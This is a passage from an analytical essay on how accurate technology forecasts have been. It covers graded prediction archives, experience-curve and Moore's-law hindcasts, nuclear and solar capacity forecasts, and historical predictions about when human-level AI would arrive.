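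| The 2022 blog post | Kurzweil, Kaku and Dixon | Various | 7%, 3% and 10% |

The average of the last column, about 40 per cent, is not a reliable estimate of how often technology forecasts come true, because the studies used different grading rules and some of their archives overlap. Several rows fall in the range that Karnofsky observes, in which people often get 40 to 50 per cent of their interesting predictions right. But Wise gave credit for predictions that were still coming true, and Albright's panel did not. Fye and colleagues failed forecasts for being too pessimistic about the date, which no judge of a "by 2000" forecast would do. *The Year 2000* is in both Albright's and Mullins's archives.

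Vague forecasts are another problem, because each judge has to decide how to count them. Karnofsky left out 69 ambiguous predictions by the three science-fiction writers. Counting them as misses lowers the combined hit rate from 44 to 37 per cent, and counting them as hits raises it to 52. Kott and Perconti removed vague statements before grading, but the judges still sometimes had to guess what an author had meant.

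Most importantly, a hit rate means little unless we know how hard the forecasts were. Kott and Perconti mention a study of 18 possible developments in mental health care. In 1981, forecasters expected nine of them to happen within 30 years and nine not to. They were right about 13 of the 18, or 72 per cent, a far higher rate than Kahn and Wiener's. But someone tossing a coin for each development would get 9 right on average, and at least 13 about one time in twenty. We have no such comparison for Kahn and Wiener. Their correct forecast that businesses would use computers everywhere tells us little about their skill if nearly every engineer in 1967 expected the same. But their 45 successes would be extraordinary if most engineers would have given the average item on the list a one in ten chance.

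We would need to compare the predictions with a poll of experts from the same year on the same 100 items, as Muehlhauser suggests, but nobody seems to have conducted one. The best substitute is to read the predictions and judge their difficulty ourselves, as Karnofsky did. He admits that others could reasonably reach a different conclusion from the same predictions.

### Four forecasts graded three ways

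Grading rules can affect a forecasting score more than the choice of forecaster does. We show this by regrading four of Kahn and Wiener's predicted innovations, with separate grades for function, form and date. We quote the pocket telephone and the artificial moons in the newspaper's short wording, and the other two in the book's.

The pocket telephone forecast is the easiest to grade. It correctly predicted that people would want to make calls away from home, that a device small enough for a pocket would let them, and that it would be in common use by 2000.

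Item 71 on the list was inexpensive, high-capacity communication, worldwide and local, for homes as well as businesses, "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes". Albright's panel rated it among the best four forecasts. Both the service and the suggested technology have arrived, since optical fibres are light pipes that carry laser light. But in 2000 most home internet users still dialled up over copper telephone lines, so a strict judge could call the forecast several years early for homes, which would be an error of quantity.

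The panel rated nuclear excavation among the four worst forecasts, although it had already been done when the book came out. The United States blasted an enormous crater in Nevada in 1962 to test the idea, and the Soviet Union made a reservoir with a nuclear explosion in 1965. Soviet engineers carried out more than a hundred nuclear explosions for civilian purposes before they stopped in 1988. Nuclear explosives could excavate, but they never came into routine use, mainly because of radioactive fallout and later because of pressure to ban nuclear tests. Under the classifying rule, the forecast is therefore an error of quantity about size.

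The 1967 forecast of artificial moons has barely come true. In 1993 Russian cosmonauts unfolded a 20-metre mirror in orbit, and it swept a faint patch of sunlight a few kilometres wide across Europe for a few hours. A second attempt in 1999 failed. We light large areas at night with lamps, but these don't fulfil the forecast because they were in use long before 1967, just as dishwashers that already existed in 1957 could not fulfil a forecast of robot servants.

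| Innovation | In general use by 2000, in the named form | Function in general use by now, by a means newer than the forecast | Demonstrated somewhere by 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket telephone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cheap high-capacity communication | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear explosives for excavation | No | No | Yes |
| Artificial moons | No | No | Yes |
| **Hit rate** | **25%** | **50%** | **100%** |

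These four predictions were chosen because their grades differ under the three rules, so the percentages can't be applied to the other 96, which include satellite television, which would pass every test, and hibernation for months, which would fail every test. None of the three rules is unreasonable. The first would have suited an investor in 1967 who needed to know what people would be using by 2000. The test in the last column is close to the one Kott and Perconti used, and it suits a government that wants to know what an enemy might be able to build. Kahn and Wiener would have looked less overconfident if Albright's panel had used that test.

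### Technologies and their effects

None of these researchers sorted the failed predictions into errors of quantity and errors of kind, but some of their results bear on the distinction. Most clearly, Wise found that predictions of technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technological changes themselves.

The Arb data show the same pattern. Arb separated predictions about what technology would be able to do from predictions about how it would interact with the economy or with culture. Subtracting the purely technical predictions from the totals in Karnofsky's tables gives the record on the rest:

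| | Technical predictions | Economic and cultural predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| All three | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) |

All three men did worse when they predicted more than the machine itself. The second column is only a rough stand-in for effects, since it could also include predictions that people would buy a device in large numbers, and Arb may have found it harder to grade claims about society. Still, the archives share no forecasts after 1940, and Wise worked more than forty years before Arb, so their agreement is some evidence that the pattern is real.

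Kahn predicted pocket telephones and home computers. The newspaper that reported those predictions also reported his warning that Americans might have a "catastrophic" amount of leisure by 2000. Americans got the telephones and computers, but most full-time employees were still working about forty hours a week.

Errors about dates seem less one-sided than the stories of robot servants suggest. Fye and colleagues found that forecasters overestimated the wait for an event about as often as they underestimated it, and Mullins found the same for long-range forecasts on many subjects. These findings don't rule out the common belief that forecasters are too optimistic, because we can calculate an error in the date only if the event has happened. Suppose that 60 of 100 forecast events have happened, 30 earlier than forecast and 30 later, and the other 40 have not happened although their dates have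 passed. The timing errors are balanced, but 70 of the 100 forecasts were too optimistic. The even split is therefore poor evidence about new proposals, some of which will never arrive, though it is good evidence about technologies that do.

Fye and colleagues compared forecasting methods and found that experts' forecasts were the most likely to describe events that eventually happened, while quantitative methods gave the most accurate dates. They concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. That is plausible, although the experts may have chosen safer events to forecast. The study's result is compatible with Wise's finding that expertise hardly helped, because he compared experts with other people, not with other methods.

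Forecasts about computing did unusually well in several of the archives. Albright sorted Kahn and Wiener's innovations into nine fields, and his panel judged about 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communications correct, compared with no more than about half in any other field. In the military archive, forecasts about sensing, command and cyber warfare scored 0.87 on average, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles scored 0.65. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers, robots and other autonomous machines were more accurate than most, but they could not explain why from their data.

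Albright attributed the difference to a steady trend in computing. By 1967 computers had been getting cheaper and more powerful for years, and anyone could see that this might continue. Falling costs also let more people experiment, which helped to keep the trend going. He advised forecasters to look for similar trends in other fields. But part of the difference may simply reflect how specific the forecasts were. "Pervasive business use of computers" names no particular machine or use, so almost any successful computer would have made it true, while the hibernation forecast could come true only if hibernation itself was achieved.

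A forecaster can also get a trend right but misjudge how people will respond to it. Dixon roughly foresaw how cheap a telephone line would become and concluded that families would install several. Instead, they bought mobile phones, and many gave up their only landline.

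## Forecasts made by extending a trend

Dixon's forecast about telephone lines combined a price trend with a guess about what families would do once lines were cheap. Researchers have no good way to test large numbers of such guesses. But past prices are recorded, so researchers can extend thousands of past price trends and compare the results with what followed. The graded archives gave some reason to expect this kind of forecast to do well, since forecasts from trends did better there than experts' opinions.

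Researchers usually measure a forecast's error as the logarithm of the ratio between the forecast and the actual value, so that a forecast ten times too high and one ten times too low count as equally wrong. If they measured the difference in dollars instead, a price forecast for something that ends up costing $100 could be at most $100 too low but could be too high by any amount.

### Costs that fall at a steady rate

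In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright studied the cost of building aeroplanes. The rule that bears his name says that the cost of one unit falls by a constant percentage every time the total number ever made doubles. A graph of this relationship is an experience curve, and its formula is:

cost = A × (cumulative production)^(−b)

*From Sputnik to Starship*, a 2026 study of space launches, estimates b at about 0.34 for the cost of sending a kilogram into space. Each doubling of the total weight launched therefore cuts the cost by about 21 per cent, since 2^(−0.34) is about 0.79.

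Moore's law depends on the calendar instead. Gordon Moore of Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years, and researchers now use his name for any cost that falls by a constant percentage a year:

cost after t years = cost today × e^(μt)

The drift, μ, is negative if the cost is falling. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) estimates it at −0.50 for transistors, −0.10 for solar modules, −0.03 for Japanese beer and −0.02 for American milk. That means transistors became about 39 per cent cheaper each year and milk about 2 per cent. The price of coal after inflation has risen and fallen for 150 years without such a trend.

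*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) found that exponential improvement is common and that computers are unusual only in how fast they improve. Bill Gates once complained that "we've all been spoiled and deeply confused by the IT model", because he thought exponential improvement was rare.

Wright's law and Moore's law are almost impossible to tell apart when cumulative production grows exponentially, as the economist Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979. Suppose a product gets 20 per cent cheaper with each doubling of cumulative production, and production doubles every three years. Its cost then falls by about 7 per cent a year, and both laws fit. Nagy and colleagues found that cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially for almost every technology they examined. The laws would give different forecasts if production suddenly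 began growing twice as fast, because Wright's law implies that costs would then fall faster, while Moore's law implies that they would fall at the same rate as before.

If making more solar modules makes them cheaper, a government subsidy that increases production will lower later prices. But cheaper modules also sell better, so falling prices may cause some of the growth in production, and it is impossible to tell how much from data in which both change smoothly.

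### Testing the rules on the past

A hindcast tests a forecasting method by giving it only the data up to some past year and comparing its forecasts with what happened afterward. Nagy and colleagues used hindcasts to compare six rules on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. Wright's law forecast best, closely followed by Moore's law. A rule based only on each year's output did worse at short range. The researchers dropped a rule that combined Wright's law with Moore's because its forecasts were too erratic, even though it fitted the known years well.

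The choice of rule mattered much less than the choice of technology. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules.

In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) tested 51 products with a different statistical model and also found that the two laws performed about equally well. They cite an earlier study by Alberth in which experience curves did far better than trends over time. Their test favored Wright's law because it used the actual later production figures, which a real forecaster would also have to predict. Farmer is an author of all three hindcast studies, and their data overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies would be.

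### How the error grows

Farmer and Lafond wanted to know how wrong such a forecast is likely to be before anyone sees the outcome. They used a simple model:

log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + noise

The noise is a random shock with standard deviation K. Each shock is permanent, so if a shortage raises a product's price by 10 per cent, every later price is 10 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been.

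A forecaster estimates the drift by averaging the last m yearly changes, then extends it t years ahead. The shocks of those t years add K²t to the variance of the error. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, with a variance of K²/m. The forecast repeats that mistake every year, so after t years the mistake is t times as large and its variance t² times as large. Adding the two parts gives:

error variance = K²(t + t²/m)

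For solar modules, K is about 0.15. With 20 past changes and a horizon of ten years, the variance is 0.15² × (10 + 100/20), or 0.34, which gives a standard deviation of 0.58. A 95 per cent range extends 1.96 standard deviations either way, and e^(1.96 × 0.58) is about 3.1, so the true cost should lie between about a third and three times the forecast. At 20 years the factor is about 6.4.

To check the formula, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies, each using six years of data and forecasting at most 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicted. The likely reason is that a year of unusually fast or slow progress tends to be followed by another like it, which the simple model leaves out. Farmer and Lafond corrected for this by adding one number, the same for every technology,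 which they fitted to the observed errors. The last column of the table shows the same example with their correction.

| Years ahead | Part from shocks (t) | Part from the estimated drift (t²/m) | 95% range, simple model | 95% range, persistent shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | factor of 1.4 | factor of 1.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.25 | factor of 2.1 | factor of 2.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | factor of 3.1 | factor of 4.6 |
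| 20 | 20 | 20 | factor of 6.4 | factor of 12 |

These ranges are wide. Suppose something costs $100 today and has a drift of −0.10. The best forecast for 20 years ahead is about $14, but the simple model's range runs from $2 to $87, and allowing for persistent shocks raises the top to about $168. The forecaster can be fairly confident that the price will fall but can't rule out a rise. A ten-year forecast that is wrong by a factor of 3.1 is off by about eleven years of progress at this rate.

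Technologies that improve faster are harder to forecast. K is 0.24 for transistors and 0.02 for milk, so the simple ten-year range is a factor of about 6 for transistors but only about 16 per cent for milk. Farmer and Lafond also found some sign that progress was slower than forecast when they looked more than eleven years ahead, but few of their series were long enough to test this.

### Nuclear power in the year 2000

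Farmer and Lafond warn that production is more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend. American nuclear power fell far below its trend. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the government agency that promoted and regulated the industry, forecast that the United States would have between 825 and 1,500 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000. A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large reactor. The country had 98 gigawatts in 2000 and has about the same today.

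The forecast followed a boom in reactor orders. *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*, a 1994 government review by Gielecki and Hewlett, reports that utilities ordered an average of 23 reactors a year between 1965 and 1973. If they had ordered at that rate from 1965 through 2000, and every reactor had been running by then, they would have had 36 × 23, or 828, reactors. At a gigawatt each, their total capacity would have been almost exactly the AEC's low figure. The AEC may not have calculated it this way, but even its low forecast amounted to assuming that the boom would last until 2000.

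Forecasts for 1980 had already gone wrong in the same direction. The IAEA, the international nuclear agency, listed how they changed between 1962 and 1974:

| Forecast made | For | Forecast capacity (GW) | Actual capacity (GW) | Forecast ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 1980 | 40 | 52 | 0.8 |
| 1966 | 1980 | 95 | 52 | 1.8 |
| 1971 | 1980 | 151 | 52 | 2.9 |
| 1974 | 1980 | 102 | 52 | 2.0 |
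| 1972 | 2000 | 825–1,500 | 98 | 8–15 |
| 1975 | 2000 | 625 (low case) | 98 | 6.4 |
| 1979 | 2000 | 340 | 98 | 3.5 |

The 1962 forecast was the most accurate of those for 1980, even though it was made 18 years ahead. Forecasters in 1971 had nine more years of evidence and were predicting only nine years ahead, but the new evidence came from the boom.

There were warning signs before 1972. Gielecki and Hewlett report that manufacturers had sold some early plants at fixed prices and lost heavily on them, so some of the growth that forecasters extended had depended on prices that didn't cover costs. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the mid-1970s, and the cost of nuclear plants kept rising. No reactor ordered after 1973 had been completed by 1994. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 brought stricter rules, but it can't explain why orders stopped, because utilities placed the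 last one in 1978.

Official forecasts fell slowly. Oak Ridge National Laboratory records that the AEC's low case for 2000 was 850 gigawatts in 1974 and that a successor agency cut it to 625 the next year. The 340 gigawatts in the table comes from a 1979 report by the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, and reflects expectations before the accident. The same report included a scenario in which the government issued no more construction permits and utilities finished only the plants that already had them. It projected 152 gigawatts by the early 1990s under that scenario, about 50 percent more than the country got, because utilities abandoned plants they had permits to build.

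The American Academy of Arts and Sciences attributes a forecast of 1,200 gigawatts for 2000 to the Energy Information Administration. That agency opened only in 1977, when official forecasts were already much lower, so the number probably came from the AEC. The Academy also describes several models from the early 1970s that forecast the country's total energy use in 2000. All were far too high because they assumed that habits formed in a period of cheap oil would continue. Only Amory Lovins's projection came close, and he had drawn it up to show that a future powered by renewables was possible, not to extend current trends.

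People often illustrate the industry's overconfidence with a line from Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the AEC, who told science writers in 1954 that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". He was not extending a trend, since no commercial reactor existed. Wellock, the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, concludes in *Too Cheap to Meter* that Strauss meant power from splitting uranium and expected it in the foreseeable future. He rejects the argument, made by defenders of nuclear power, that Strauss meant fusion, which nobody had yet made work. But he also concludes that Strauss was speaking for himself. Strauss had told the audience that a serious government body should not indulge in predictions, but that as a private person he felt no such inhibition. The AEC's forecast of 1972 is much better evidence of what officials believed.

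### Solar power

In 2009 the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises the governments of industrialised countries, made roughly the opposite mistake about solar power. The world then had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, and the IEA projected 244 by 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016, and by the end of 2025 it had more than 2,000 gigawatts, more than eight times the projection for 2030.

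For many years the IEA's projections showed annual solar installations staying roughly level after publication, while actual installations kept growing. The agency says these scenarios work out what existing policies would lead to and are not predictions. This describes the method fairly, but governments and investors used the scenarios as forecasts, and installations grew partly because solar power was becoming cheap enough to need less help from policy.

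Forecasters also underestimated the fall in costs. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6 per cent a year, and the largest was below 6 per cent. The cost actually fell by 15 per cent a year. Over ten years, a fall of 2.6 per cent a year leaves 77 per cent of the original cost and a fall of 15 per cent a year leaves 20 per cent, so the average projection for 2020 was almost four times the actual cost.

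They then made their own forecasts using Wright's law and error ranges of the kind Farmer and Lafond had tested. They concluded that switching quickly to solar, wind and batteries would probably cost less than staying with fossil fuels. Because costs in their model depend on production, this forecast applies only if the world builds the equipment.

Extending the trend in costs would have worked better than most of those projections. A solar module cost $256 per watt in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 money, and 82 cents in 2013. Farmer and Lafond expected the price to keep falling by about 10 per cent a year, which implies 27 cents by 2024. Late that year Chinese manufacturers were selling modules for around 10 cents, or 7 cents in 2013 money. The forecast was almost four times the actual price, but it correctly predicted a fall, and the price was just inside the model's 95 per cent range of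 about 6 cents to $1.24. Tariffs made modules more expensive in the United States, where prices were nearer the middle of the range.

The trend in capacity was a poorer guide. Farmer and Lafond calculated that if solar energy kept growing by 42.5 per cent a year, it would supply 20 per cent of the world's energy by 2027. They contrasted this with an IEA scenario, meant to be optimistic about renewables, in which solar modules supplied 16 per cent of electricity in 2050. In 2024 solar power supplied about 7 per cent of the world's electricity and a smaller share of its energy. The IEA scenario was probably too cautious, since solar's share of electricity needs little more than one further doubling by 2050 to reach it. But solar will not come near 20 per cent of all energy by 2027. Farmer and Lafond had warned that they had no good error estimate for their extrapolation, and they noted that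 a similar extrapolation for nuclear power in 1980 would have failed.

### Trends that level off

Some trends have to stop because the quantity has a limit. In a 1983 article on the future of marriage, quoted in the EUISS review, the sociologist Kingsley Davis observed that if the employment rate of married American women aged 25 to 44 kept rising as it had between 1960 and 1980, it would match married men's rate of 97.1 per cent in fifteen years. According to the EUISS, the rate for married women levelled off at 60 per cent in the early 1990s. That figure probably covers women of all ages, so it makes the gap between the projection and the outcome look too large. Among all American women aged 25 to 54, about 77 per cent were working or looking for work in 2000, still far below 97 per cent, and the share has hardly changed since.

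Davis may not have been forecasting. He described what would happen if the old pace continued, and his exclamation mark suggests that he found the result startling. Official forecasters did not expect the pace to last. *The 1995 labor force* (Fullerton and Tschetter, 1983) presented the government's projections in the same year, and in its middle scenario women's participation accelerated and then tapered off. The projected total labour force for 1995 was 131.4 million, and the actual figure was 132.3 million, an error of less than 1 per cent. This was a good forecast, although a total can hide errors that cancel out.

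Earlier official projections were less accurate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How accurate were projections of the 1980 labor force?* (1982) found that the projection made in 1965 for women aged 35 to 44 was wrong by 15.2 per cent, and that the one made in 1976, only four years ahead, was wrong by 7.2 per cent. For men aged 55 to 64, the 1965 projection was 12.3 per cent too high.

It is hard to see a limit coming, because growth towards a low ceiling looks at first like growth towards a high one. The usual model is the logistic or S-shaped curve:

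share after t years = L / (1 + (L/s − 1)e^(−rt))

Here L is the ceiling, s the starting share and r the initial rate of growth. Suppose two products each start with 1 per cent of a market and at first grow by nearly 40 per cent a year (r = 0.34). One will eventually reach 20 per cent of the market and the other all of it. After five years their shares are 4.5 and 5.2 per cent, and ordinary noise in the figures could hide the difference. After fifteen years they are 18 and 62 per cent. A forecaster needs to know L early, when the data are least useful for estimating it. Hubbert could assume a value because geologists had estimated how much oil there was, but nobody had a comparable estimate of how many women would eventually want jobs.

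A levelling-off can be just as hard to recognise once it has begun. When the participation rate of all American women slipped from 57.5 per cent in 1990 to 57.4 in 1991, the Social Security Administration blamed the recession and expected the long rise to resume, perhaps more slowly. The rise did resume, but it stopped at about 60 per cent around 2000, and the rate has since fallen to about 57.

### Technologies without a data series

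The hindcasts cover only technologies that lasted long enough to leave a record. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten consecutive years of data on both cost and production, and a product whose unit kept the same function throughout. Artificial moons, human hibernation and the metal butler have no such record.

Farmer and Lafond narrowed their sample further by dropping 13 of their 66 technologies because their costs had not clearly fallen. One of these was nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen by about 13 per cent a year over the period they examined. This was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but they used each technology's whole history to decide, and a forecaster in 1970 could not have known that nuclear power belonged with the 13. Their method might have coped with nuclear power, since a steadily rising cost is also a trend, but we can't tell from the published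 test.

About three-quarters of the 53 remaining technologies are chemicals, and the data on many of these stop in the early 1970s because the source is a book published in 1972. Many of the chemicals, such as ethylene and polystyrene, are made from oil or natural gas, and the price of crude oil quadrupled between December 1973 and February 1974. Many of the hindcasts therefore stop just before the event most likely to have broken their trends.

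The error formula therefore applies only to a technology that people go on making for much the same purpose. Suppose half of all proposed technologies reach that stage, and a 95 per cent range works as intended for those that do. Only 0.5 × 0.95, or about 48 per cent, of all the forecasts will be right, and better cost data cannot raise that figure above 50 per cent. Extending a measure of what AI systems can do raises the same problem, because the formula covers the measure and not how people will use the systems. An oil refiner in 1890 could have forecast the price of kerosene perfectly for the next thirty years without knowing that by 1920 his customers would be buying mostly gasoline.

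## Single predictions about AI, from 1956 to now

The founders of artificial intelligence had no data series to extend, so they predicted what later programs would do from what a handful of early ones did. In January 1956 Herbert Simon, a social scientist in Pittsburgh, told his students that he had built a machine that could think. He meant the Logic Theorist, a program he had written with Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw to search for proofs of theorems in logic. That summer a workshop at Dartmouth College gave the new field its name.

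### Four predictions for 1967

In a 1957 lecture, written with Newell and published the next year, Simon made four predictions for the next ten years. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the lecture at length. The first three predictions were that a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it, that one would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and that one would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. The fourth was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or, in the full wording given by Gigerenzer and Goldstein in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, of "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs".

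The chess prediction was thirty years too early. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997. A chess expert quoted in Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* remembers laughing at the prediction because he "knew too much about chess". In Stewart's *Herbert A. Simon* (1994), an interview for *Omni* magazine, Simon admitted that he had been off by a factor of four and that the job would take 40 years instead of ten. Forty years from 1957 is 1997, so his revised forecast was right to the year. He said he had originally expected a huge increase in work on computer chess, which never came.

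When the theorem arrived depends on what counts as important. In 1976 two mathematicians used a computer to check well over a thousand cases in their proof that four colours are enough for any map, but they had devised the proof themselves. Twenty years later a program called EQP found a proof on its own. *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* (McCune, 1996) describes this proof, which settled a question from the 1930s by showing that two kinds of algebra are the same. But according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Corrections and Comments on Robbins Story in the NY Times*, the theorem has only a few theoretical applications and no known practical ones.

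In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved a problem whose importance nobody doubts. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the proof shows that they can sometimes "blow up", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed that the 166-page proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it. Human mathematicians were also closing in on a solution. If the proof stands, the theorem prediction came true in 2026 at the latest, 59 years after the deadline. If EQP's theorem counts, the prediction came true 29 years after the deadline.

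The music prediction was either fulfilled before Simon made it or has no clear date of fulfillment. In the 1957 lecture he mentioned that a computer at the University of Illinois was already composing, and that a competent judge had called the result aesthetically interesting. In 1994 he offered much the same evidence as proof that the prediction had come true. He had played recordings of computer music to several professional musicians without telling them what it was, and they had found it aesthetically interesting. But he had predicted that critics would find "considerable aesthetic value" in the music, which is a higher standard.

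Psychologists were slow to adopt the fourth idea. Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, whose leaders were sympathetic to it, was still not running any simulations of thinking in 1969. In 1965–66 the center's computer ran for an average of 83 hours a week, of which 56 were spent on debugging and maintenance. Even in Simon's department, most of the younger psychologists resisted the idea. It spread after personal computers reached laboratories in the late 1970s, and many psychologists now describe thinking as computation, although most of their theories are not programs.

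| Prediction for 1967 | Best candidate | How late |
|---|---|---|
| Chess champion | Deep Blue, 1997 | 30 years |
| Important new theorem | EQP, 1996, or OpenAI's model, 2026 | 29 or 59 years |
| Music of considerable aesthetic value | Illinois compositions of the 1950s and 1960s, by Simon's later test | Not late, or no agreed date |
| Most psychological theories | Computational theories from the late 1970s, read loosely | Over 10 years, or not yet |

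Simon counted three of his four predictions as correct. When he listed them in 1994, he used weaker wording for two of them. The theorem had to be "significant" rather than important and new, and the music had to be "of aesthetic interest". In Rapaport and Simon's 1998 email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, he called the four "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. A strict judge in 1967 would have counted none of them as correct. But computers later beat the chess champion and proved new theorems, so Simon's mistake about chess and mathematics was an error of quantity.

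### Any work that a man can do

Simon's most quoted forecast is that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date it to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book, but Muehlhauser (2016) traces it to 1960. The deadline was therefore 1980, or 1985 by the later date.

Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in many jobs. But people can have a comparative advantage, in the economists' sense, even if machines are better at every job, as long as they are less far behind in some jobs than in others. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by leaving the typing to him, because every hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend on legal work. Simon may have believed that machines would be able to do all human work and that people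 would still have jobs.

The technical claim failed, and machines still can't do every kind of work a person can. Simon's forecast about jobs was much more accurate. He expected people to keep their greatest advantage over machines in rough physical surroundings, some unfamiliar kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face service, and in 1985 people still did nearly all of that work.

The most extreme prediction of the period may have been invented. In the *Life* magazine article *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being "in from three to eight years". The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and a few months later it would be a genius. Other researchers supposedly thought this was a little optimistic and said it would take 15 years.

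Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser gives good reasons to distrust the reporter. Darrach misspelled the name of Shakey, the robot he was covering, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He claimed that with the right equipment Shakey could explore the Moon for months without direction from Earth, although it could barely get down a straight corridor. He also described following the robot from room to room, but Bert Raphael, one of the project's leaders, said that his team was changing computers at the time and never demonstrated anything for Darrach.

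As with Kelvin and the aeroplane, a genuine statement is almost as good an example. Minsky wrote in 1967 that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". If a generation is 30 years, his deadline was 1997. He later recalled agreeing with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years. Muehlhauser could find no version of McCarthy's joke from before 1977, by which time the early optimism had already failed.

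The British mathematician I. J. Good left a more useful record because he kept giving dates. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he named 1978 as the year when machines would begin to design better machines and science would advance explosively. By 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years. His predicted date had become about 15 years later in the 11 years since his first guess.

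### When the hype happened

Muehlhauser places the peak of excitement about human-level AI between 1956 and 1973. He concludes that later accounts exaggerated some of the period's best-known predictions. By the mid-1970s most researchers had realised how hard the problem was, and few discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect.

A second boom came in the early 1980s, but it was mainly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow tasks. One helped configure orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Researchers coined the phrase "AI winter" in 1984, near the height of this boom, to warn one another that disappointment might follow. The forecasts Muehlhauser examined include only three published predictions of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992. So AI researchers have not promised it in every decade,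 although he describes his search as incomplete and unsystematic.

Some people in the field made more careful forecasts, but we rarely hear about them. J. C. R. Licklider wrote in 1960 that people would set the goals and judge the results while computers did the routine work. He thought this partnership might last 15 years before machines could think alone, but added that it might last 10 or 500. That range was too wide to be of much use for timing, but he predicted very well how people would work with computers.

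Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, suggested in 1961 that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a new kind of computer, in which no single component had a simple, describable job. The artificial neural networks that now do both fit this description reasonably well, though they run on fairly conventional chips. In 1963 he warned that forecasters extend the past in a straight line when technology grows exponentially (an error of quantity), and that they predict faster trains and overlook the aeroplane (an error of kind).

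A careful observer in the 1960s might have been able to tell that Shannon was a better guide than Simon. Muehlhauser thinks that someone who spent 40 hours studying the field would probably have sided with the sceptics, especially after 1965, when the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a critique that Muehlhauser considers largely correct. But he admits that he reads Dreyfus with hindsight.

### Always twenty years away

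People often joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tested this on a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range.

The joke was partly true. Of the 95 predictions, 34 (36 per cent) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. The others were scattered so widely that gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a second joke, that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

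Armstrong and Sotala had reasons to expect poor forecasts before they looked at the data. Experts judge well when they repeat a task often and quickly learn whether they were right, but nobody had ever seen a human-level AI, and most forecasters would wait decades to find out. They also distinguished between grind and insight. We can predict fairly well how long a known amount of work will take, but not when somebody will have a new idea. Many forecasters calculated when computers would match the brain's processing power and assumed that the remaining work was grind.

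Their most quoted finding was that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions. They counted 21 of 62 expert predictions (34 per cent) and 13 of 33 non-expert ones (39 per cent) in the 16-to-25-year range. This comparison was a mistake because the database did not record who was an expert, as Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts reported in 2016. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that recorded how each forecaster had reached the prediction, and one of its categories was "expert authority". An expert who used a model instead of intuition could therefore end up among the non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error. It doesn't affect the cluster around twenty years, which can be counted without dividing the forecasters into groups.

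They also observed that 15 predictions whose dates had already passed looked much like the rest, and took this as a hint that the newer ones suffered from the same biases. But human-level AI did not exist in 2012, so every prediction whose date had passed was a failure. With no successes to compare, we can infer little from a resemblance to the failures. If human-level AI arrives in 2035, a forecast of "twenty years" made in 2015 will have been right, even though the same forecast made in 1965 was wrong by half a century.

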